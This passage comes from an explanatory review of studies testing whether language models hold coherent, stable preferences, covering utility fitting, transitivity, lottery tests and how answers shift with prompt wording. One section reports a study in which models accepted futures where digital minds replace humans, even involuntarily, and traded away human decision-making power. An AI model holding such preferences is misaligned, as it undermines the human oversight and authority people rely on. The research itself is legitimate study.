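Unequal variances remove this guarantee. Let x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. An outcome with a vague description might behave like z, with a utility that varies widely between comparisons. Here, x beats y with probability 0.92 because both have little noise, but y beats z with probability only 0.61, and x beats z with probability only 0.63. The strong form requires x to beat z with probability at least 0.92. The preferences still form no cycle, and the ranking is x, y, z.

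Human choices show the same pattern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives figures from an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. One explanation is that two chocolate candies are easier to compare than a chocolate candy and a fruit snack. But these figures pool many people's choices, and people who each have a fixed ranking could produce them exactly if 58% ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last and the rest had various other orders. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the strong form as very demanding and notes that numerous experiments have refuted it. It would therefore be odd to use it to test whether language models have preferences at all.

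| Case | x over y | y over z | x over z | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | holds | holds |
| Unequal variances | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.63 | fails | holds | holds |
| Snacks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | fails | holds | holds |
| x and z very hard to compare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | fails | fails | holds |
| Cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | fails |

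No Thurstonian model with independent noise can produce the last two rows. The cycle would need means that form a cycle too, since x beats y more than half the time exactly when μx is greater than μy. The fourth row takes slightly more work. Write d(x,y) for √(σx² + σy²). Like a distance, d(x,z) is never more than d(x,y) + d(y,z). So

(μx − μz)/d(x,z) ≥ [(μx − μy) + (μy − μz)]/[d(x,y) + d(y,z)],

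and the right-hand side lies between (μx − μy)/d(x,y) and (μy − μz)/d(y,z). This means p(x,z) can't fall below the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z), which is the moderate form.

These results depend on the noise being normal. Makhijani and Ugander give a counterexample for other kinds of noise, a set of four dice known as Efron's dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has six 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the utilities of four outcomes varied like these dice, the choices would form a cycle even though the noise was independent. A violation of the weak form therefore rules out independent noise that is normal, even with unequal variances, or that has the same distribution for every outcome. It doesn't rule out every model with independent noise.

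Chawla and colleagues treat the strong form as a property of all random utility models, and in nearly all their tests they found larger violations of it than sampling noise would explain. The strong form does hold for these models as they define them, with the same noise distribution for every outcome. But they also name the Thurstonian fit in *Utility Engineering* as an example of the approach they are testing, and that fit gives each outcome its own variance, so it can accommodate many violations of the strong form. Violations of the moderate or weak form would be better evidence against the fit.

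Even the weak form is hard to confirm. Most statistical tests start from the assumption that it holds and check whether the data contradict it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that finding no contradiction may just mean there were too few data. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption, that the weak form fails somewhere, and checks whether the data contradict that.

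This is a strict standard, because every set of three outcomes has to pass. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million such sets, and a few near-ties would be enough to keep the list from passing. The test also needs answers about every pair, which adaptive selection is designed to avoid. Toyoda's simulations involve at most 15 items, with 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. With about 20 answers per pair, a researcher might confirm the order of a few well-separated outcomes, but not of the whole list.

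### What a good fit shows

If one set of utilities predicts most of the held-out choices, a single ordering summarizes the model's choices well under the conditions tested. This is a substantial finding because there would be no reason to expect the predictions to succeed if the choices came from unrelated biases.

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices doesn't show that the model contains such a function or that the function causes those choices. A program could store a table of 124,750 answers copied from a person with a clear ranking. A utility function would fit its answers perfectly, but the program would hold no utilities and would never compare two numbers. Economists often use "utility" in this "as if" sense, meaning that the chooser behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function, whatever goes on inside. Chawla and colleagues interpret their inferred orderings this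 way and say that the orderings don't imply any mechanistic explanation. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) examines whether a transitive model might account for random choices generated by preferences that are not transitive.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models represent utilities internally, beyond just choosing as if they had them. They ran each outcome through a model on its own, recorded the model's internal activity, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, to estimate the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. In larger models the probe predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did, which they call direct evidence of these representations.

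The probe shows that the model's internal activity contains enough information to recover the ranking, which rules out some crude alternatives, including a table that stores only the answer to each pair. But that activity also encodes much of a sentence's meaning, and the researchers trained the probe on the model's own choices. The probe might therefore have learned to combine features such as "harms people" and "costs money" into a value that the model never computes. One could check this by training a probe on a second model's activity to predict the first model's choices. If the second probe did equally well, the first probe's success would be weak evidence about how the first model chooses.

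Showing that a utility causes the choices requires an intervention. If a utility for the kayak drives the choices, lowering that value inside the model should make the kayak lose more often against all 499 alternatives. By contrast, changing one entry in the program's stored table would change the answer for only one pair.

### From a ranking to tradeoffs

A utility function that only ranks options is called *ordinal*. Determining how much money a car is worth, or how large a risk is worth taking for a prize, requires more structure than a ranking.

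A researcher can estimate an exchange rate between money and another option, such as "you receive a car", by including many different sums in the list. GPT-4o ranks the car between $1,000 and $10,000, and smaller steps would narrow the range. The sum that ties with the car gives the exchange rate. This works even if the distances between utilities aren't meaningful, because any transformation that preserves the order also preserves ties. But it does require true ties, which are hard to identify when a model always answers "A". The rate may also change with the amount, since a model that trades one car for $3,000 might not trade ten cars for $30,000. Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different quantities and calculate exchange rates from it.

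Lotteries are the other source. A *cardinal* utility function has meaningful distances, and the expected-utility property supplies them. For a lottery L that yields outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, the property requires

U(L) = Σᵢ pᵢU(oᵢ).

A researcher can use this to build a scale by assigning $10,000 a utility of 1 and $1,000 a utility of 0, then varying the odds of a lottery between them until the model is indifferent between the lottery and the car. If that happens at a 70% chance of the $10,000, the car's utility is 0.7. The zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are fixed.

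The gap between two means in a Thurstonian fit measures how reliably the language model picks one outcome over the other. The means look cardinal, but this gap can differ from how much better the outcome is. A model might choose $101 over $100 every time, which would produce a large gap even though the extra dollar is worth little. It might waver between two medical policies because they are hard to compare, even if much is at stake. Si makes the same point about people, who may waver because a comparison is difficult or because they value the options nearly equally.

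Lotteries can test whether the two scales agree. In the earlier example, x, y and z had means of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. An even chance of x or z should have a utility of 0.4, so the model should be indifferent between this lottery and y. Replacing each mean with its exponential gives 2.72, 1.49 and 0.82. The order is the same, but the lottery is now worth 1.77, so the model should prefer it to y. Because both sets of values rank x, y and z the same way, testing these predictions takes a choice between y and the lottery.

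Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of test by including lotteries among the outcomes and fitting utilities to them. Some lotteries stated their odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others did not state them, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that victory should be an average over the possible Democratic winners. They report that for both kinds of lottery, the gap between the fitted utility U(L) and the expected utility was smaller in larger models. The election version is harder to interpret, because a mismatch could come from an error in either the model's preferences or its beliefs about who is likely to win.

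## Whether models' choices are coherent

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their appendix lists 28 open models. They fitted each model's utilities to its choices on 8,965 pairs of outcomes, about 7% of all possible pairs, with ten answers for each order of the two outcomes. Their evidence that coherence grows with "scale" is mostly that it rises with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

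### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness by average confidence. For each pair of outcomes, they take the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, then average these shares over pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3%, or about 18 answers in 20. Across models, average confidence correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.87. Mazeika and colleagues treat average confidence as a proxy for completeness, but they concede that a decisive model's preferences could still be "merely random arrangements".

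They sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They report that this probability fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip.

The more detailed figures in the NeurIPS conference version don't quite match these percentages. For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, the base-10 logarithm of the cycle probability is −1.61, or about 2.5%. For a simulated model that answers at random, it is −0.484, or about 33%. The paper cites an appendix for the calculation, but the appendix with that letter is about limitations.

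The definition matters because sampling noise can produce cycles even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a model picks the outcome it ranks higher 90% of the time on every pair. If one answer decides each pair, 9% of triads will contain a cycle. If the majority of 20 answers decides it, almost none will. GPT-4o's rate is about a thirteenth of the random model's, which is a large drop whichever definition is used. But even a 1% rate across the full list's 20.7 million triads would mean about 200,000 cycles.

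The best evidence for a ranking is that the fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's majority choice on 92.0% of randomly drawn pairs held out from the fit, compared with 50.3% for the random model. Across models, this accuracy rose with MMLU scores (correlation 0.76).

The random model is the main experimental addition since the February 2025 preprint. Its average confidence was 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. In a new limitations section, Mazeika and colleagues concede that utilities represent absolute moral prohibitions badly, since a rule that nothing can outweigh needs an infinite value. The preprint's conclusion referred to "genuine internal utilities". They later dropped "genuine", but added the claim that their work is the first to establish that language models have "meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense".

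### How far easy comparisons go

Random answering is a weak baseline, and a model with a very coarse ranking could do much better. For example, a model might sort the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from catastrophes at the bottom to medical breakthroughs at the top. It would always choose the outcome from the better group, and it would make a firm but arbitrary choice for each pair within a group.

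About one in six random pairs of outcomes falls within a single group. Utilities fitted to this model's choices would predict every choice between groups and half of the choices within groups, or 92% of all choices. A cycle can occur only among three outcomes from the same group. About 2.7% of triads meet this condition, and a quarter of those would be cycles.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Six groups (imaginary) |
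|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Held-out choices predicted | 92.0% | 50.3% | 92% |
| Probability of a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% | 0.7% |

Nothing suggests that GPT-4o works like the six-group model, but the headline figures can't rule it out, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-4o ranks outcomes of similar value. The six-group model's ranking determines five out of six of its choices, but the model has no consistent preference between similarly valued outcomes, such as a horse and a kayak.

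A better test would report accuracy separately for pairs with similar utilities and pairs with very different ones. Another option is to use a list of similar items, such as the 50 jokes that Chawla and colleagues used, because a model can't so easily sort them into obviously good and obviously bad.

### Lotteries and means to an end

In the lottery tests, models with higher MMLU accuracy had a smaller gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility. The correlation was −0.87 when the odds were stated and −0.68 when they were implied. Mazeika and colleagues take the result for implied odds to mean that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula.

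A model that replaced an even chance of $100 or nothing with the average payout of $50 would fail the test unless $50 happened to lie halfway between nothing and $100 on its utility scale. But a model that ignored the odds and placed every two-prize lottery halfway between its prizes on that scale would get even-odds lotteries exactly right, so lotteries with uneven odds are more informative. Measurement noise could also explain part of the trend. If weaker models' fitted utilities are noisier, their gap will be larger even if they treat risk the same way as stronger models.

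The experiment on instrumental value asks whether models value some situations because of what they lead to. It uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted with a higher salary or burned out and gone from the company. Hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time, and not working for it leads there 20% of the time. If r₁ is the value of promotion and r₂ the value of burning out, then a chooser who cares only about the ending should assign these values to the starting states:

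V(works hard) = 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂

V(doesn't) = 0.2r₁ + 0.8r₂

The difference is 0.5(r₁ − r₂), so hard work's advantage should be half of promotion's advantage over burnout. The researchers found the r₁ and r₂ that best matched each model's utilities for the four states, then measured the remaining error. Models with higher MMLU accuracy tended to have lower errors (correlation −0.56). When the researchers replaced the transition probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much higher and the trend disappeared (correlation 0.13).

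This control shows that the formula doesn't fit just any set of four utilities, but it doesn't show that the model values hard work as a means. People tend to approve of effort for its own sake, and a model that had learned to approve of effort and promotion separately would also fit the realistic probabilities and not the unrealistic ones. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could tell the model that Bob's company hands out promotions by lottery and see whether the utility of his hard work drops. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a related manipulation in its tests of tradeoffs, comparing a game's final round with a game that has more rounds to come. An option that a model values only as a means should lose its appeal in the final round.

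### From coherence to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems. In an appendix, they defend a thin sense of this claim, in which a utility function is a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent holds. Any chooser with coherent preferences has a utility function by definition, so in this sense the conclusion adds little to the results. But they also contrast their findings with the view that models are passive tools, and write that AIs are "acquiring their own goals and values". That claim is much stronger, and supporting it requires more than showing that models' preferences are coherent.

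Anything that scores options one at a time can easily make coherent choices. For example, a program that always picks the longer of two sentences has complete and transitive preferences, apart from ties, and a utility function predicts its choices perfectly. Low cycle rates show that something like a single score lies behind most of a model's choices, but not what that score measures.

Models' choices may be coherent because they reflect common opinion. Web text makes it clear that curing a disease is better than receiving a coffee mug, and a model that has read enough of it could avoid cycles by recognizing which outcome most writers would call better. This would also explain why coherence rises with MMLU scores, since a model that knows more facts probably also knows more about common opinion. Similarly, a model that knows the populations of cities will rank them by size almost without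 cycles, but this doesn't show that it values large cities.

This objection is incomplete, because people also absorb many of their values from those around them. A person who learned as a child that cruelty is wrong still holds that value. If a model is reporting common opinion, its choices should match that opinion and shift when a prompt describes a society with different views. If the ranking is the model's own in a stronger sense, it should stay the same in such cases and influence what the model does when nobody is asking for its preferences. Most people, if asked, would reject some of the tradeoffs the researchers inferred, such as unequal weights on lives in different countries. If those tradeoffs hold up despite the dispute over how to measure them, they would be evidence that the model isn't simply reporting common opinion.

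Ajayi and colleagues' objection to fitting a utility function after the fact also applies here. Testing on held-out pairs partly addresses it, because the researchers fix the utilities before checking the predictions. But the held-out pairs come from the same 500 sentences and prompt, so the test provides little evidence about new outcomes or improved versions of old ones.

### Why larger models rank outcomes alike

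More capable models also agree more with one another, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They treated each model's 500 utilities as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Across 21 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba, the more capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU accuracy and found that the spread of their utilities fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Most of the models also had similar preferences on a separate list of 150 proposals for US policy.

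The researchers suspect that models' rankings are similar because developers pre-train large models on much of the same text. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by comparing models before and after assistant training. The rankings could also become more similar later, when companies train their assistants toward similar ideals of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Some of the convergence may come from less noise in the measurements rather than a change in rankings. Independent noise in two sets of measurements lowers the correlation between them. If two models' true rankings have a correlation of 0.9, the measured correlation will be 0.27 when only 30% of the variance in each model's measured utilities reflects its ranking, and about 0.86 when 95% does. When a small model often picks answers by their position, the utilities fitted to its choices are mostly noise, so measured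 similarity would rise with capability even if all the models had similar rankings from the start.

Easy comparisons can also make models seem more alike than they are, since two models that agree only on catastrophes and cures will look quite similar over the whole list. Models' choices may also reflect different assumptions about the state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues consider this a particular concern when comparing models, although they saw little distortion in practice.

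Evidence from newer models is limited and informal. CivAI, a US nonprofit, built a demo that puts ethical and political questions to 20 models. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a journalist's ten test runs of a question asking models to pick their favorite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of AI companies. Nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, whose company xAI built them, although the older Grok 3 chose Gandhi. One question can't establish a ranking, but the two exceptions suggest that a developer's choices after pre-training can make a model answer differently from others, even if they share most of their pre-training text.

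*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, November 2026) tested recent models more broadly, with questions about AI strategy and the long-term future, including how to run a leading AI laboratory and how to allocate philanthropic money. The models' preferences were "surprisingly similar" on many questions. They were fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the change was not voluntary. They generally accepted a loss of human decision-making power in return for large enough gains in welfare, but rejected bargains with rogue AIs. They also favored several centers of power over domination by one AI. They disagreed more about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development.

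If these answers hold up, they count against the idea that models just report common opinion, since it is hard to believe that most people would accept the involuntary replacement of humanity. The models might instead be reproducing a narrower body of writing about AI and the future. But the evaluation took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and language models wrote its code. A model called Astra also refined the wording of some questions, which may have biased them toward answers that similar models tend to give. Gundlach calls the work preliminary and still plans to test how robust the answers are. His findings also concern agreement between models, and models that agree with each other could still each have any number of cycles in their preferences.

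### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A paper from early 2026 seems to point the other way on scale. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same question. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

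The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of a model's errors the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, even though the two halves were similarly accurate.

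Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy general knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length.

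The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise without the model becoming more erratic overall. Suppose a model picks the wrong one of two possible answers with probability p. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is 1 − p. If a better model cuts p from 0.9 to 0.1, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 90%, but the variance is 0.09 in both cases. The squared bias, which is the consistent part of the error, falls from 0.81 to 0.01.

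The share can also fall with improvement. A model that gets each of ten easy questions wrong 20% of the time has an error-incoherence of 80%. A better model that always gets nine right and always misses the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0. (The main analysis in the paper uses a different measure of error, based on the probabilities that models assign to each option, but the researchers found similar patterns with squared error.)

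None of this conflicts with a fall in preference cycles. Error-incoherence can be measured only when a question has a correct answer, and whether a kayak is better than a horse has none. The cycle test measures whether choices on different pairs are consistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged 20 answers per pair before fitting the utilities, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model that picked the outcome it ranks higher only 70% of the time on every pair would give noisy answers but still have a perfectly transitive ranking. The studies agree where they are most comparable. Most random pairs from the list of 500 outcomes are probably easy, and larger models also became more consistent on easy questions in the study by Hägele and colleagues.

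Mazeika and colleagues worry about models that increasingly maximize utilities nobody chose. Hägele and colleagues instead expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a bad goal, especially on long tasks. One of their transcripts is also a reason for caution about relying on single-letter answers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. The model may still have had a preference, since differently worded answers can reflect the same one. But models' errors became least consistent when they reasoned at length, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" prevents that. A direct test would let models reason for a long time about outcomes of similar value and then count the cycles in their preferences.

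## How answers change with wording, order and language

A model can have almost no preference cycles under one prompt and still rank the same outcomes differently under another. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for this by changing the prompt, fitting the utilities again, and computing the Pearson correlation between the old and new mean utilities. The correlation is near 0 when the two lists are unrelated and 1 when they match apart from their zero point and unit. They varied the language (English and six others, including Arabic and Korean), the spelling and punctuation, the phrasing of the question, the option labels (such as Red and Blue in place of A and B), and the software engineering text before the question.

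The reported correlations are high for both models under all five variations. This is good evidence against the simplest skeptical explanations. If GPT-4o's utilities came from a bias toward the letter A or from quirks of English wording, the correlations would not stay high when the options were relabeled and the questions translated into Korean.

For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues generated random utilities, which don't correlate with anything. A model can beat this baseline just by ranking cures above catastrophes in both languages.

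### Why a high correlation allows many reversals

The imaginary model that sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal groups could keep those groups in every language but shuffle the outcomes within each group when the language changes. If its utilities were evenly spaced, its utilities in any two languages would have a correlation of 35/36, or about 0.97. Yet the model would have no stable preference between any two outcomes in the same group, and about 8% of all pairs would change order from one language to the next.

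The same thing happens without groups. If the utilities in two languages follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that change order is arccos(r)/π. The chance that a given pair reverses depends on the gap between its utilities in the first language, measured here in standard deviations (SD) of the whole list.

| Correlation | All pairs reversed | Pairs 0.1 SD apart | Pairs 1 SD apart |
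|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 41% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 31% | almost none |

At a correlation of 0.95, the preference would reverse in about 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs, mostly those whose outcomes have similar value. The model would therefore look less stable to a researcher who compared a kayak with a horse than to one who compared a kayak with the end of poverty.

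Some of these reversals would come from sampling noise and not from the language. Running the English survey twice would help separate the two, because the correlation between the runs can serve as a ceiling for the correlation between languages. The ceiling could be noticeably below 1, because Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's mean utilities depend more on the number of answers per prompt than on the temperature.

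All five changes also keep the same task, in which the model compares two outcomes and answers with a single label. Studies that change the form of the answer have found much less stability.

### Changing the form of a survey

Khan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four possible answers on a scale, such as "Very important" to "Not at all important". The researchers listed the answers in ascending or descending order and asked for either the answer's number or its full text. These changes significantly shifted every model's answers, often by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, which the researchers used as a threshold.

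The comparison here is between the effect of format on models and the differences between countries among people. It shows that a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the answer scale for a cultural leaning. People's survey answers also depend on format, but the comparison doesn't cover that effect, so it can't show that models are less stable than people.

In the experiment with job application letters, the researchers changed four things: the role the model played, the number of points on the rating scale, whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, and whether it had to give reasons first. Asking for reasons produced the largest shifts. The effect size was 0.77 for letters that differed in long-term versus short-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence versus restraint, but only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the scale had a significant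 effect on five of the six dimensions, though never one above 0.09. (The formula in the paper multiplies each mean by its share of the ratings, which would halve the difference between two groups of equal size. The sizes are therefore hard to interpret, but the significance tests would work either way.)

These results don't necessarily conflict with the high correlations. Both letters in a pair were rewrites of one original, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. They were probably close in quality, and choices between close options should reverse most easily.

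Khan and colleagues ran two further tests, which bear less directly on whether a model has a stable ranking of its own. One tested whether a match with a culture on some issues predicts a match on others. Models answered a 24-question survey as if they came from one of 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, regrouped them using only some of the dimensions, and measured how well the groupings agreed. With few dimensions the agreement was close to chance, and with most dimensions it rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groupings. Real survey data from people showed a similar pattern, so extrapolating from a few questions is risky whether the answers come from models or people.

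The other test measured whether a prompt can make a model answer like the people of a given country. With one prompt, the average distance between models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. With a prompt that the researchers had optimized on half of the questions, it was 1.94 times. On average, a survey from another country would therefore be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating that country. Part of the gap may be an artifact if each country's score is an average over many people, since a model that must pick one of four answers can't match an average exactly. Bad imitation is also weak evidence against a stable ranking, since a model's own stable preferences might make it imitate other people badly.

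Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in particular circumstances, but they object to inferring it from one narrow set of prompts.

### Short decisions and long answers

Assistants usually answer questions about values in paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values behind models' short decisions with those in their longer answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values supporting each action. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Honesty and courage support disclosing it, while privacy and independence support keeping quiet.

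For the short answers, the model chose an action in each dilemma. The researchers treated the dilemma as a match between two teams of values and rated all 301 values with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team video games. A value gained points when the model picked the action that value supported. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labeled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

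The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families. Assistant training made them somewhat more consistent. Even the long answers disagreed with one another. The values in lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the values in lists of 5. Lists of different lengths generally agreed even less on 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

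A weak correlation here could mean that the models' values change with the length of the answer, or that one of the two measures is poor. For example, a model might open with the argument that is easiest to explain, regardless of what it would decide. Noise also explains some of the result. One model, OLMo 7B, ordered its values inconsistently even when the researchers repeated the same long prompt, so its long answers could hardly have matched its short ones. Every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues claim coherence mainly for much larger models, so the study barely tests that claim. Its results do make it risky to use a small model's one-word choices to predict the advice it will write out in full.

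### Who is to blame?

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested larger models on longer texts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to say whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or decline to give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in several ways. The researchers counted how often the verdict on a rewritten post differed from the majority verdict in three runs on the original.

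| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Cues that favor or blame the narrator | 10.8% |
| Rewriting the post in a different narrative form | 24.3% |

Irrelevant details do seem to have a small effect on the models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the surface edits as harmless because 7.5% is within the models' "noise floor" of 4–13%, but that floor is too high for a fair comparison. It is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, and three runs have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the majority. When a model's answers vary between two verdicts, the fair threshold is between a third and two thirds of the floor. GPT-4.1 exceeded even the unadjusted floor, changing 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits against a floor of 3.9%.

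The narrative rewrites had a much larger effect, but it is unclear which part of the rewrite was responsible. Some versions told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". Others stayed in the first person and only dropped the forum's vocabulary, asking "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. The first-person versions still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person ones. Much of the effect may therefore come from leaving the forum's format rather than from changing the viewpoint. Leaving the format also meant using a different evaluation prompt.

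The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. Requiring an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text that developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5% overall, including 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models respond freely, 55% of the verdicts changed. This figure is less reliable because another model had to infer a verdict from each response, and two people who classified a sample of the responses agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

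Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. But they tested different ways of asking on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, changing 8.9% of the time after edits to the post, compared with 54% for verdicts that no one was at fault. (These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 12.4%, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.) A sample with a larger share of unstable verdicts would show more changes whatever the researchers varied.

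The changes were also more common on posts where the model had already given different answers to the identical prompt. This is consistent with a ranking that is stable in clear cases but easily changed near ties. The instability still matters because people are most likely to ask for advice about unclear cases. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts when asked in a different way.

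### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Reversing the order of two options is an especially clean test because it leaves the wording of both unchanged. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) ran it on 30 models, with 960 prompts each, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). The researchers also varied the option labels, the scenario, and a deadline by which the results would count.

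Without a deadline, some models had a clear preference for the larger sum, and others mostly followed the order of the options.

| Model | Chose the later, larger sum when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum an average of 55% of the time across both option orders, which looks like near-indifference. Mazeika and colleagues would interpret it that way, because they treat choosing the same letter in both orders as a sign of indifference. Their main evidence is that averaging over both orders improves predictions of held-out choices.

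Averaging over both orders removes a bias toward one position, whatever its cause. Let d be the strength of a model's preference for x over y, and let b be the strength of its bias toward the first option. Suppose the model chooses x with probability Φ(d + b) when x comes first and Φ(d − b) when x comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly when d is above zero, however large b is. If each pair appeared in only one order, the bias would look like a preference for whichever outcome came first and would distort the fitted utilities. Averaging should therefore improve the predictions even if the model is never indifferent.

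For example, let d = 0.2 and b = 2. The model picks x 98.6% of the time when x comes first and 3.6% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 51%. Without the habit, it would have picked x 58% of the time. A researcher would record a near-tie and mistake the consistent "A" answers for indifference, because the habit masks the model's slight preference for x.

GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but this also doesn't show whether it was indifferent or had a habit of answering "A". An indifferent model could answer this way, but so could a model whose habit outweighs small preferences but not large ones, such as those at $1,000 and $10,000. True indifference should hold at only one sum or over a very narrow range, while a habit could produce "A" in both orders over a wide range, perhaps from $2,000 to $6,000. Testing sums in small steps would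 show how wide the range is.

A more direct test would be to tell GPT-4o to answer "B" whenever it has no preference. If "A" was its way of expressing indifference, it should switch to "B" on those pairs without changing its other answers. A habit unrelated to indifference should be harder to redirect in this way.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a case that indifference explains poorly. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost always chose it in either order. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, made the same choice in both orders in at most 6% of the paired prompts, and otherwise mostly picked whichever option came first. Improving one option should easily sway an indifferent chooser, but raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. If the model had ignored the later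 sum because it would arrive too late, it should have taken the $20,000. Most likely, the model failed to apply the deadline and chose by position instead.

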